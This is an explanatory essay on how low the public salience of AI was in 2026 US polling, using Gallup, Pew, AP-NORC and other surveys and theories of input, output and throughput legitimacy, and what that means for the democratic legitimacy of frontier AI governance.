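# Low Public Salience of AI and the Democratic Legitimacy of Frontier AI Governance

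## What do salience, legitimacy and frontier AI governance mean?

Most Americans want artificial intelligence (AI) slowed down or kept under control. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten wanted the government to give human control a high priority (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures for the same month, about 1 per cent of respondents named the advance of computers and technology as the country's main problem.

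Companies, legislatures and public agencies are making decisions about the most capable AI systems, and some of those decisions will be hard to undo. Political scientists use "salience" to mean the weight people give to an issue. "Legitimacy", an older and more contested term, refers to what entitles someone to decide on behalf of others. Both words have looser everyday meanings that would blur the problem, so they need careful definitions before any discussion of the evidence.

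### Direction, intensity, salience and knowledge

The direction of an opinion about AI is whether a person wants development to go faster, go slower or carry on as it is. Intensity is how strongly the person holds that opinion. Salience is how much the issue matters to the person relative to other issues, for example when choosing between two candidates. Knowledge is what the person knows about AI. A headline such as "Public worried about AI" could refer to any of these.

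Ruth, an invented voter, is a hospital pharmacist who strongly agrees that AI companies should slow down. When she votes, though, she thinks about prices first, then health care, with AI a distant third. She uses a chatbot at work every day and can list the mistakes it makes with dosages, but she doesn't know which companies train the largest models or whether any law applies to them. If a pollster asks her about the speed of AI, she is counted in the large majority who want it slowed, but if asked to name the country's most important problem, she says grocery bills. A senator who has seen only the answers on speed may think her vote depends on AI, although he is much more likely to lose it over prices.

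Researchers who study the strength of attitudes draw similar distinctions. Miller and Peterson (2004) list importance, certainty, extremity and knowledge as distinct attributes of strength, which suggests that even "intensity" combines how sure people are with how far they stand from the middle. These attributes do tend to occur together. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion*, an analysis of a 1988 telephone survey of 746 Indiana residents about the federal budget deficit, found that people who gave the issue more weight knew more about its possible causes and solutions, were less likely to take a neutral position, and were more likely to sign petitions, attend meetings and write letters. A single survey cannot show whether attention led to knowledge or knowledge led to attention. People can also call an issue important without knowing much about it. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience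 in British elections*, used data from the 2005 British Election Study and found that people often named an issue prominent in the campaign as the most important without being particularly knowledgeable about it. Some of them may have been reporting what the campaign was about rather than what mattered most to them.

Salience is the hardest of the four terms to define. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) concluded that political scientists increasingly used the concept but left it underspecified and at times contradictory. Most of them measure it with Gallup's open question to Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) pointed out that an "important problem" combines the issue's importance to the voter with the distance between what the voter wants and what exists. Importance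 is the weight *b* that the voter attaches to the issue, and a voter's weights across all issues add up to one. The distance is |*S* − *Q*|, where *S* is the voter's preferred position and *Q* is the actual policy or state of affairs. In the simplest version of the model, an issue's score is *b* × |*S* − *Q*|, and the voter names the issue with the highest score.

Suppose Ruth's weights are 0.5 for prices, 0.3 for health care and 0.2 for AI, and her distances on a ten-point scale are 6, 5 and 9. Multiplying each weight by its distance gives scores of 3.0 for prices, 1.5 for health care and 1.8 for AI, so she answers "prices", although AI is where the world is furthest from her wishes. If inflation eases and her distance on prices falls to 2, the score for prices drops to 1.0 and AI becomes her most important problem, even though her view of AI has not changed.

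Wlezien found evidence of this in Gallup's record. Between 1973 and 2000, Americans named economic problems more often when the leading economic indicators worsened, and foreign problems more often when dislike of Russia, his proxy for a threat to national security, rose. Asking about the most important "issue" instead makes little difference. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the answers were strikingly similar and still mostly reflected how bad people thought a problem was. A low figure for AI is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because some people who consider AI important may name a more pressing problem. This may be especially likely with AI, since much of what worries people about it lies in the future and the question is about the present.

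### Frontier AI and who decides about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a medical question. A model that counted as frontier AI three years ago may be unremarkable now. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and they have tended to base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets it at 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated, because better methods let developers build a stronger model with less computation.

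Frontier AI governance is the set of public and private decisions about whether and how companies build, test, release and restrict frontier models. Six kinds of decision matter most here, and company executives make the first three.

Frontier AI developers decide whether to train a larger model, which commits money and computing power to a long run before anyone knows exactly what it will produce. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing it. Developers also decide whether and how to release a model. When Meta offered the weights of Llama 2 (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download in July 2023, it gave up any practical means of recalling the copies. Finally, developers set safety thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stricter safeguards. Anthropic has had a published policy of this kind since 2023. The company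 writes the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, with its board overseeing the policy.

Legislatures pass laws. For example, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the EU's AI Act in 2024. Standards bodies write technical standards, which are nominally voluntary but can become binding in practice once customers or regulators insist on them. Experts nominated by national standards organisations wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Governments sign international agreements. Ministers and diplomats from the United States, China and other countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023. No parliament had to ratify it because it was non-binding.

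Voters elect some of these people and have never heard of most of the others, but the elected ones are not always closer to public opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage. On the pace of AI, some unelected executives were therefore closer to the majority than the president was. Whether that gives the executives any better claim to decide depends on what legitimacy is.

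### Two senses of legitimacy and three sources of it

Normative legitimacy is the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is whether the people subject to a decision accept that right, which a survey can in principle measure. Either can exist without the other, as when the public resents a court that acts within its powers or defers to a ruler who has no right to rule.

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) writes that an argument for normative legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collectively binding decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. Perceived legitimacy can be seen in behaviour, and Scharpf elsewhere connects legitimacy with people's willingness to refrain from noncompliance, civil disobedience and violent protest. He regards it as relational rather than a fixed property of a policy or political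 system. On this view, an institution might have enough legitimacy for a minor rule but too little for a burdensome one.

Low salience makes perceived legitimacy hard to observe, because people who have never thought about a decision have neither accepted nor rejected anyone's right to make it. Questions about trust are not quite a substitute. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to do a good job of handling AI, but this is a judgement of competence, and someone can hold it while fully accepting that Congress is entitled to legislate.

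Scharpf uses Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to explain what could create a duty to obey. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, which requires decisions to originate in the authentic preferences of those they bind, so that citizens obey themselves when they obey the law. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, which requires decisions to serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Output legitimacy also includes protections that many summaries leave out. Constitutional rights, independent courts and the accountability of office holders stop those in power from serving themselves or oppressing a minority.

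Scharpf's colleagues have disputed whether results deserve equal standing with participation, and some called the idea a distortion of the democratic principle. Scharpf later said he would put output first, since solving such problems is what justifies having rulers at all. The disagreement matters for the executives who want a slowdown. If they slowed their own work, the outcome would match what most people say they want, and it might well be good for them. But the executives' claim to legitimacy on the input side would still be weak, because the decision would not have originated with the public and they could reverse it next month without asking anyone.

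Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, argued that this pair leaves out everything that happens between the public's demands and the finished policy. Schmidt developed the term "throughput legitimacy" for the quality of that process in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It has five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation with interested groups. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt, 2019) describes input legitimacy as political, throughput legitimacy as procedural, and output legitimacy as a matter of performance.

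To see how these terms differ, suppose a national legislature requires every developer to submit each new frontier model to a public testing agency and wait for approval before releasing it.

The rule has some input legitimacy because elected representatives voted for it and it matches what large majorities say in polls. But if no candidate campaigned on it and hardly anyone voted with it in mind, those preferences are only weakly connected to the law, and the legislature could probably have voted the other way without political consequences. The connection would be even weaker if the agency had imposed the rule on its own authority.

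Output legitimacy depends on the rule's effects, including whether the tests catch dangerous models, whether the benefits justify delaying access for patients, firms and other users, and whether the agency avoids targeting companies that have annoyed the government. These effects could take years to judge, and there would be little evidence of a disaster that the tests had prevented.

Throughput concerns how the agency works and how officials draft the rule. Efficacy requires enough skilled testers to finish on time. Transparency requires the agency to publish its criteria, and accountability, on Schmidt's account, also requires a forum, such as a parliamentary committee, to scrutinise what the agency did. Inclusiveness and openness depend on whether the officials drafting the rule consulted unions and consumer groups as well as developers. Schmidt counts this consultation as throughput,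 but counts outside pressure, such as a march demanding the rule, as input.

In Schmidt's account, strong input can sometimes make up for mediocre output, and vice versa. The public will not accept an exemplary procedure as an excuse for a bad policy or the lack of a voice, but a bad procedure undermines both input and output legitimacy. If the public learned that the developers had quietly written the agency's tests, neither the legislature's vote nor a clean safety record would fully repair the damage. Schmidt developed this argument for the European Union, and it depends on how the public reacts, so it may hold less well where few people are watching closely enough to react.

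The scheme fits companies less neatly. Scharpf was writing about authority to bind people, backed by state coercion, and a company that trains a model doesn't order anyone to do anything. But his work also covers decisions that affect people who had no part in them. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where no one had authorised its decisions. A model released in California similarly affects people in Nairobi. *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999) adds that economic and legal integration weakens governments' capacity to solve problems and, with it, their democratic legitimacy. A country that regulates its own developers while its citizens use models from abroad could be in that position.

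Low salience most directly affects input legitimacy, since people can hardly take part in a decision they are not following. A court can review an agency's procedure without a large audience, and a model can be safe even if the public paid no attention. The remaining questions are how low the salience of AI really is, given the limits of the usual survey question, and whether, if it is as low as it appears, that weakens anyone's right to decide.

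## How high does AI rank among Americans' priorities?

AI ranked low among Americans' priorities throughout 2026, however pollsters asked about it. The figures varied mostly because the questions differed. About 1 or 2 per cent of people mentioned AI when they had to name an issue themselves or choose one from a list. The figure was 3 to 6 per cent when they could choose two, and 35 per cent when a pollster asked them to rate AI separately.

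### Answers in people's own words

Gallup asks an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, then sorts the answers into categories. For the June 2026 reading, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone. No category is specifically for AI. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1 per cent in April, below half a per cent from May to July, and at 1 per cent again in August and September.

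The category only loosely matches concern about AI. A parent who complains about children's phones might be counted in it, while a warehouse worker who expects a machine to take his job might be counted under unemployment. But few answers about AI could have been missed this way. Unemployment and jobs stood at 1 per cent in September, so even if all of those answers had really been about AI, the two categories together would have come to only about 2 per cent.

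The leading answers that month were the government and poor leadership, at 30 per cent, followed by the cost of living at 13, the economy in general at 11 and immigration at 10. Technology was at 1 per cent, level with education, crime, national security, abortion and the environment. Politicians have won and lost elections over several of these issues, so an issue can have political force even when very few people think of it first.

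Gallup also lets people name more than one problem. The answers added up to between 133 and 137 per cent in every month from March to September, or roughly one extra answer for every three people. Even so, technology stayed at 1 per cent or less.

A differently worded open question produced much the same result. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveyed 3,554 adults for the Pew Research Center from 6 to 12 July and asked about half of them to say, in their own words, which single issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Only 2 per cent named technology or AI, even though a question about what politicians should discuss gives people more reason to name AI if they think it is going well enough today but Congress is neglecting it.

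### Choosing from a list

If few people named AI in response to open-ended questions only because they didn't think of it, many more should choose it when pollsters include it in a list of issues.

AI also ranked low when people could choose only one issue. For its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), Navigator Research interviewed 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts from 5 to 14 May and asked them to pick from a list the one issue that they thought Congress most needed to treat as "a top priority". AI and housing each got 1 per cent, the conflict with Iran got 2 per cent and government corruption got 15 per cent. Navigator had not offered AI as an answer in any of its four previous surveys, going back to February 2025.

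In polls for the news outlet Puck (2026), voters picked the country's biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16, shown in random order. In July, 2 per cent put AI first and another 2 per cent put it second, while 45 per cent put the cost of living first or second. In April, 1 per cent had put AI first and 3 per cent had put it first or second. A 2026 poll by The Argument, an online magazine, found that 6 per cent of respondents put AI among their top two issues.

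AI ranked higher on Puck's July list than its 4 per cent share suggests. It tied with taxes and came ahead of race relations, education, gun rights, abortion and drug abuse. Nine issues ranked higher, including the environment at 6 per cent. Nearly half the respondents named the cost of living as one of their two choices, so issues in the lower half of the list got a few per cent at most, and their order depends on small numbers of people.

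Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, compared a much longer list of issues and found AI 29th out of 39. Such a ranking can separate issues that would all round to 1 per cent in other polls, but it depends heavily on how the pollster divides up the issues. Puck's list has separate entries for the cost of living, for jobs and the economy, and for taxes. If a pollster merged the three into "the economy", AI would rise in the ranking even if no respondent changed their mind. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the issues are, so the 29th could be almost as important to people as the 20th, or much less important.

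### Rating one issue at a time

The high figures come from questions that do not make people choose between issues. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,119 adults, 85 per cent cited the economy as a midterm priority, 84 per cent living costs and 64 per cent the war with Iran. AP-NORC's October ratings also put the economy at 85 per cent, and AI at 35. On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) noted that AI was well behind. The Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) found that this was the focus voters in both parties wanted.

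Other pollsters' October ratings put the same issues at the top. In *Economy Is Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) found for Pew that 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found for Gallup that voters rated the economy, health care and the Iran war as most important. She also found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues, which is possible only with ratings, because moving one issue up a ranking moves another down. A group alarmed about the state of the country can give almost every issue a high rating, so its high rating for AI may reflect that alarm more than concern about AI itself.

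AI ranks higher still when pollsters ask about concern or fear instead of importance. Daniller and colleagues asked how concerned people were about several economic matters, and 49 per cent of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 54 per cent for the price of electricity and 44 per cent for people who want work being unable to find it. In the same Pew survey, carried out in a single week, 2 per cent of those asked said technology or AI was the topic they most wanted to hear candidates talk about.

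AI ranks higher among Americans' fears than among their priorities. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on an October survey by Chapman University in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or not having enough money for the future. Yet money worries dominate every list of priorities, and AI is near the bottom of most of them. People can fear something that may happen years from now and still want Congress to deal with their current expenses first.

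### How 1 per cent and 35 per cent can both be right

The same person can truthfully leave AI out of one poll and call it important in another. Ruth, the invented pharmacist, has weights and distances that gave scores of 3.0 for prices, 1.8 for AI and 1.5 for health care. When Gallup asks for the most important problem, she says grocery bills, and if she stops there, she adds nothing to the technology category. When Puck's pollster asks for the biggest issue and then the second biggest, she names AI second. When AP-NORC asks about AI by itself, she says that it matters, as she does for prices and health care.

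Three features of the questions affect these results. First, a list or a direct question reminds people of issues they would not have thought of in the few seconds before answering. Second, allowing several answers lets people name an issue that is only their second or third priority. Third, ratings don't limit how many issues a person can endorse. The October percentages for the economy, living costs and Iran add up to 233, so the average adult endorsed more than two issues from those three alone.

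We can roughly gauge the limit's effect with simple arithmetic. If 85 per cent of adults rate the economy as important and 35 per cent rate AI as important, at least 20 per cent must rate both as important, because 85 and 35 add up to 120. More than half of the adults who rate AI as important therefore say the same of the economy, and the true share is probably much higher. If a pollster makes them choose between the two, many will choose the economy. Comparing different surveys is rough, but for every 35 adults who rate AI as important, only about one names technology when Gallup asks.

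The same holds for other questions that contain the word "priority". The AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and found that eight in ten wanted the government to give human control of AI a high priority, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. But the question included no competing priorities, so respondents could agree without choosing what would have to wait.

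### What happened when Pew asked the question two ways

Comparisons between pollsters alone can't establish these explanations, because pollsters differ in their samples, dates and wording. In Pew's July survey, Daniller and colleagues avoided that problem by dividing the sample in two and asking both halves the same question about the one issue they would most like candidates to discuss. The 1,793 people in the first half answered in their own words, while the 1,761 in the second half chose from five named issues or picked "Other" and typed an answer.

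| Issue | Own words (%) | From the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27 | 47 |
| Health care | 4 | 19 |
| Immigration | 7 | 14 |
| Foreign policy | 4 | 5 |
| Education | 1 | 5 |
| Technology and AI | 2 | not on the list |
| Other issues | 28 | 8 |
| No issue named | 28 | 2 |

The margin of error was 2.8 points for each half, and therefore about 4 points for a difference between them. The increases for the economy and health care are far larger, so the form of the question must have caused nearly all of each increase.

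Part of the explanation is that answering in one's own words takes more effort than choosing from a list. More than a quarter of the people who answered in their own words named no issue, compared with 2 per cent of those who had a list. Nearly all of Pew's respondents answered online, where it is easy to leave a box empty. In each month from March to September, only 2 or 3 per cent of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, perhaps because it is harder to say nothing to an interviewer on the telephone.

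If respondents who named nothing are left out, the economy's share of the open answers rises from 27 to about 37 per cent, which closes roughly half the gap with the list version. The same correction raises health care's share only from 4 per cent to between 5 and 6, still less than a third of its share in the list version. Most people who chose health care from the list would evidently not have named it unprompted, although they preferred it to the economy once they saw both.

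Issues left off the list also got fewer answers. In the open version, government ethics and reform, Donald Trump and election integrity got a combined 14 per cent. In the list version, Pew's category for government ethics and Trump, drawn from answers people typed under "Other", got 3 per cent. Most people who would have mentioned corruption seem to have chosen one of the five listed issues instead.

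Like corruption, AI was not an option on Pew's list, though far fewer people had raised it in their own words. Only 2 per cent named AI in the open-ended version, and it was not listed separately among the typed answers in the list version. Someone who saw only the list results could have wrongly concluded that nobody wanted candidates to talk about AI.

AI was not among the five issues on Pew's list, and those issues gained very unequally. Health care's share grew almost fivefold, immigration's doubled and foreign policy's hardly moved. With a gain like health care's, AI might have reached 9 or 10 per cent, while a gain like foreign policy's would have left it at about 2. AI got 1 and 2 per cent when Navigator and Puck included it on longer lists, which suggests that its gain would be closer to foreign policy's. But health care also had few rivals on Pew's short list, so it remains uncertain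 how AI would do on such a list.

### How much a 1 per cent result can move by chance

The margin of error of 3 or 4 points that newspapers often report for a poll of 1,000 people is for results near 50 per cent. Applying a 4-point margin to a 1 per cent result would give a range from minus 3 to 5 per cent, which is impossible at the lower end and too high at the upper end.

For a simple random sample, the standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 1,001, this is 0.31 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.6 points.

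Real polls are less precise than that, because pollsters have to give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population. Gallup (2026) notes with its July figures that its margins of error include this effect. The reported margin for the June poll was 4 points, whereas the formula gives 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,001 people, the number Gallup interviewed. The poll was therefore about as informative as a simple random sample of 600. For six people out of 600, or 1 per cent, an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.2 per cent. The range is lopsided because a share can't fall below zero.

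Rounding can also make small changes look larger. Gallup prints an asterisk for anything under 0.5 per cent. Ignoring the survey weights, five people out of 1,001 come to just under 0.5 per cent and would appear as an asterisk, while six come to 0.6 per cent and would appear as 1. One extra person could therefore produce the whole apparent rise between July and August.

A change from 1 to 2 per cent between two monthly polls would also mean little. Both polls have sampling error, so after allowing for weighting, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the change. Technology would have to rise from 1 to about 3 per cent before comparing the two polls could rule out chance. Puck's increase from 1 per cent in April to 2 per cent in July is therefore too small to read as a trend.

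The low level is much more certain than the monthly movements. If the true share had been 3 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred polls like Gallup's would have found 1 per cent or less. Gallup found results that low in seven consecutive months, from March to September. Combining several months and comparing them with the same months a year earlier is a more reliable way to detect real change, because pooling the interviews reduces the error.

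### Importance, bad conditions and votes

Even a perfectly precise figure would be open to Wlezien's (2005) objection that the question mixes an issue's importance with how bad things are. Gallup's record on the economy shows how large this effect can be. Mentions of economic problems reached 86 per cent in February 2009, during the financial crisis, but were at 10 per cent in January 2020. Americans probably had not come to care that much less about their jobs and savings. The economy had improved, so they named other problems.

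Pew's older telephone polls contain a smaller example. In August 2006, 12 per cent of registered voters most wanted candidates to talk about petrol and energy prices. In June 2018 only 1 per cent did, although people still had to buy petrol.

The current 1 per cent may therefore understate how much people care about AI. If the share naming technology rose to 10 per cent after an AI system caused a serious accident, the increase could mean that people had started to care more about AI, or that they had cared all along and now had a problem to name.

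Ratings avoid some of this trouble, but they let people rate every issue as important, whereas in Wlezien's model giving more weight to AI means giving less to something else. Forced-choice questions require that tradeoff but record only a person's first choice and perhaps the second. To measure the weights, a pollster could ask people to divide 100 points among ten issues according to how much each matters to them, regardless of how things currently stand on that issue. Such a question is tiring to answer, and people would probably use round numbers, but it would distinguish a voter who gives AI 20 points from one who gives it 2, while Gallup's question groups them together if both name inflation.

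It is not settled which of these measures best predicts votes. Forced-choice questions are probably the better guide, because an election also forces a choice, and a voter can't back one candidate on prices and the other on AI. The 35 per cent is therefore better treated as a rough ceiling on the share of people who would vote on AI than as an estimate of it. The 1 per cent is not a good estimate either, because votes also depend on what the candidates offer.

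Suppose Ruth, who gives prices a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.2, is choosing between two candidates for the Senate. On the ten-point scale, the first candidate is one point closer to her view on prices, and the second is six points closer on AI. They agree on health care. The first candidate's advantage is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second's is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so she votes for the second. AI has decided her vote, although she would still tell Gallup that grocery bills are the country's most important problem. If both candidates had held the same position on AI, it would not have affected her choice, even if she had given it a weight of 0.9.

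Daniller and colleagues found that in July 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33 per cent on the budget deficit and 21 per cent on immigration. Another 24 per cent agreed with the Republicans on AI and 21 per cent with the Democrats. Some of the 51 per cent may dislike both parties' positions, and others may not know what they are. Either way, they have little reason to switch parties over AI, so even a survey that measured their concern perfectly would not find that it affected their votes.

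## When, where and over which AI issues does public concern become a priority?

During 2026 Americans became more worried about AI's effects on jobs, the environment and the places where companies build data centres, but the share who named AI as the country's main problem hardly changed. Data centres are the closest to an exception, because many voters say they would hold them against a politician.

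### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question over time, and few questions about AI have been asked for long enough. Gallup has long asked workers whether they worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, and in 2023, 22 per cent did. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share was 27 per cent, up from 20 per cent in 2025.

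Over the same year, the share of adults extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 per cent, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. That is a large change, though a sudden shock can produce a much faster one. Daniller and colleagues found that the share of adults very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34 per cent in January 2026 to 56 per cent in July, after the United States began military action against Iran.

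General unease about AI had risen earlier. The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life went from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still about 50 per cent in 2025.

All of these questions measure worry. The few repeated measures of priority, such as Gallup's monthly question and Puck's polls, barely moved during 2026. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, a share similar to that in Puck's polls.

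Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation drawing on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, found that AI had risen in importance over the previous year more than any of the other 38 issues on the firm's list. An issue can rise the most and still rank 29th. If AI went from 1 to 3 per cent on some measure while the economy went from 40 to 41, AI would have gained more points and tripled its share, but few people would be basing their vote on it.

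Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had overtaken guns, abortion, child care, climate change and petrol prices in Blue Rose's ranking. Puck's July poll also ranked AI above guns and abortion, but not above the environment. AI probably lost its lead over petrol prices over the summer. Blue Rose also has some stake in the result, since its presentation shows that videos about AI and the economy won Democrats more support than videos on other topics. AI's rise from a very low starting level is still credible, because workers' fears for their jobs and worry about the environment were growing at around the same time.

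### Other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is much weaker, partly because pollsters there have often not offered AI as an answer. For Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), adults in 107 countries and areas named their country's most pressing problem, but Gallup sorted the answers into 12 categories too broad to show where AI ranked. The economy was the largest category, with a median of 23 per cent across countries, followed by work at 10, politics and government at 8, and safety at 7.

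Respondents to YouGov's long-running British tracker choose up to three issues from a fixed list, and EU citizens surveyed for the Standard Eurobarometer choose up to two. Neither list included AI in 2025, so neither survey could have detected concern about it. Britons surveyed for Ipsos's monthly Issues Index answer in their own words, so it can better detect a new issue, but up to 2025 AI had remained far below the leading concerns.

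### Data centres, jobs and loss of control

"AI" covers several largely unrelated issues, and people do not give them equal weight. Data centres provoke the most political anger. In September 2025, a poll for the news site Heatmap found Americans evenly split, with 44 per cent for building data centres and 42 per cent against, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. By the following May, seven in ten opposed one in their own area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Part of the difference is due to the question, because people often accept in general what they would oppose near their homes. But Pew asked the same questions in January and September, and *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that views had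 become more negative, although many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

In October, Saad found that 30 per cent of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. This is a rating of importance, so the share who would switch candidates over a data centre must be smaller. Another Pew question is more useful to politicians because it concerns their own actions. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8 per cent liked them for it.

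Electricity bills explain some of this. Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas* reports that a Wisconsin utility raised its rates faster than inflation as data centres expanded, and that 76 per cent of the state's voters thought the centres' costs outweighed their benefits. A Wisconsin voter angry about her bill may well tell Gallup that the country's main problem is the cost of living, so some of the concern that AI causes is not recorded as concern about AI.

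More people worry about jobs than about data centres, but fewer are worried when the question is about themselves or a relative. In Blue Rose's March survey, 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and 56 per cent that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. Only 52 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason. That figure should be at least as high as the 56 per cent, since any reason includes AI. Mentioning AI seems to have added some worry by itself, which is a reason to be careful with every number of this kind.

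A surprisingly large number of people prioritise loss of control when a pollster lists it with other AI issues. In the AP-NORC survey, about as many adults gave a high priority to human control as to protecting workers. Deepfakes also rate highly. In 2025, 76 per cent of adults told Pew it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI had made a picture, video or text. Concern about children's chatbots is harder to rank, because a parent alarmed by them could give a pollster an answer about children, schools or mental health rather than AI.

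Data centres made up by far the largest share of the AI policies on candidates' websites, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. A voter who cared equally about data centres and human control of AI would therefore have heard far more from candidates about data centres.

### Does anger about data centres extend to frontier safety?

Public concern about AI shows little sign so far of becoming a priority. Gallup's technology category stayed flat while opinion was turning against data centres. Complaints about the centres are mostly about bills, water and land, and governments can meet them without affecting how a company tests a model. California Insider's *AI data centers top of mind for voters as midterms approach* notes that President Trump signed a deal in March under which large technology companies would supply their own power for new data centres.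 If that keeps household bills down, the anger may fade while the companies train larger models.

Two findings in *Poll*, by the Republican firm Cygnal, however, suggest that some opponents of data centres may be expressing a view of AI as a whole. Opposition had grown most among suburban women, Midwestern voters and people aged 30 to 54, rather than among those living closest to construction, and people far from any site can't be objecting to the noise. Concern was also strongest among voters worried about costs and control, but "control" could easily mean a town's control over its own land.

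Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports that only 29 per cent of respondents thought the need to compete with China mattered more than the strain data centres impose. Trump has also used competition with China as an argument against slowing AI down. Voters who reject that argument for data centres may also reject it for AI models, though we cannot assume they will. A proper test would survey the same people before and after a developer proposed a data centre nearby, asking each time how much weight they gave to safety testing.

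Local anger about data centres could also affect frontier AI. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a nationwide moratorium on data-centre construction. Since frontier models need enormous computing power, a moratorium would probably slow their development, even if all its supporters were concerned about electricity rather than AI safety.

### What moves an issue up and down

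Worry alone may never make AI a priority for someone like Ruth, the invented pharmacist. Her weight for AI is 0.2, and her distance from what she wants is already 9 on a ten-point scale. Even if things got as bad as the scale allows, her score for AI would rise only from 1.8 to 2.0, still short of the 3.0 for prices. For AI to overtake prices, either prices have to improve or some of her weight has to shift from prices to AI. A shift of a little over 0.08 would put AI just ahead, with both scores at about 2.5.

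Personal experience can make an issue more important to a voter. One swing voter in Raw Story's *Pollster reveals fight flying under radar that's enraging swing voters* described a countywide fight over data centres in which about 40 people stood to lose their homes, and said it had nearly put them off voting. Another, from Pittsburgh, complained that it made no difference who was governor or mayor because they were all in favour. These are only two people, but their remarks show how an issue can matter a great deal to someone without giving them a reason to choose one candidate over another.

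Sudden events can do the same for millions of people at once. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called them focusing events. They are rare, and they cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow. They affect a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, Congress had been deadlocked over liability for oil spills for more than a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. Birkland also found that events change the agenda more when organised groups are ready to use them, as environmental groups were after the spill. Data centres don't fit his definition, because they are built, and electricity bills rise, over months. An accident with a frontier model might fit, although one that slightly damaged computers everywhere would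 have no obvious location or group of victims.

Attention usually fades afterwards. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using the environment as his main example. At first, only experts care about a problem. Then the public discovers it and becomes alarmed, but is confident it can be solved. Interest declines once people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and the issue then enters a long period of occasional, brief revivals. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when only a minority suffers from the problem and the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few. Both conditions seem to hold for data centres, at least while most people's bills are unaffected. He also observed that agencies and programmes set up during the burst of attention tend to outlast it. A short period of public alarm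 about AI could therefore matter for decades, depending on what legislators had ready at the time.

Concern about climate change and the environment in Britain has risen and fallen in a similar way. Ipsos recorded it at 35 per cent in July 1989, just after the Green Party took 15 per cent of the vote in the European elections. It was mostly in single figures in the early 2010s, then reached a record 40 per cent in November 2021, during the Glasgow climate summit.

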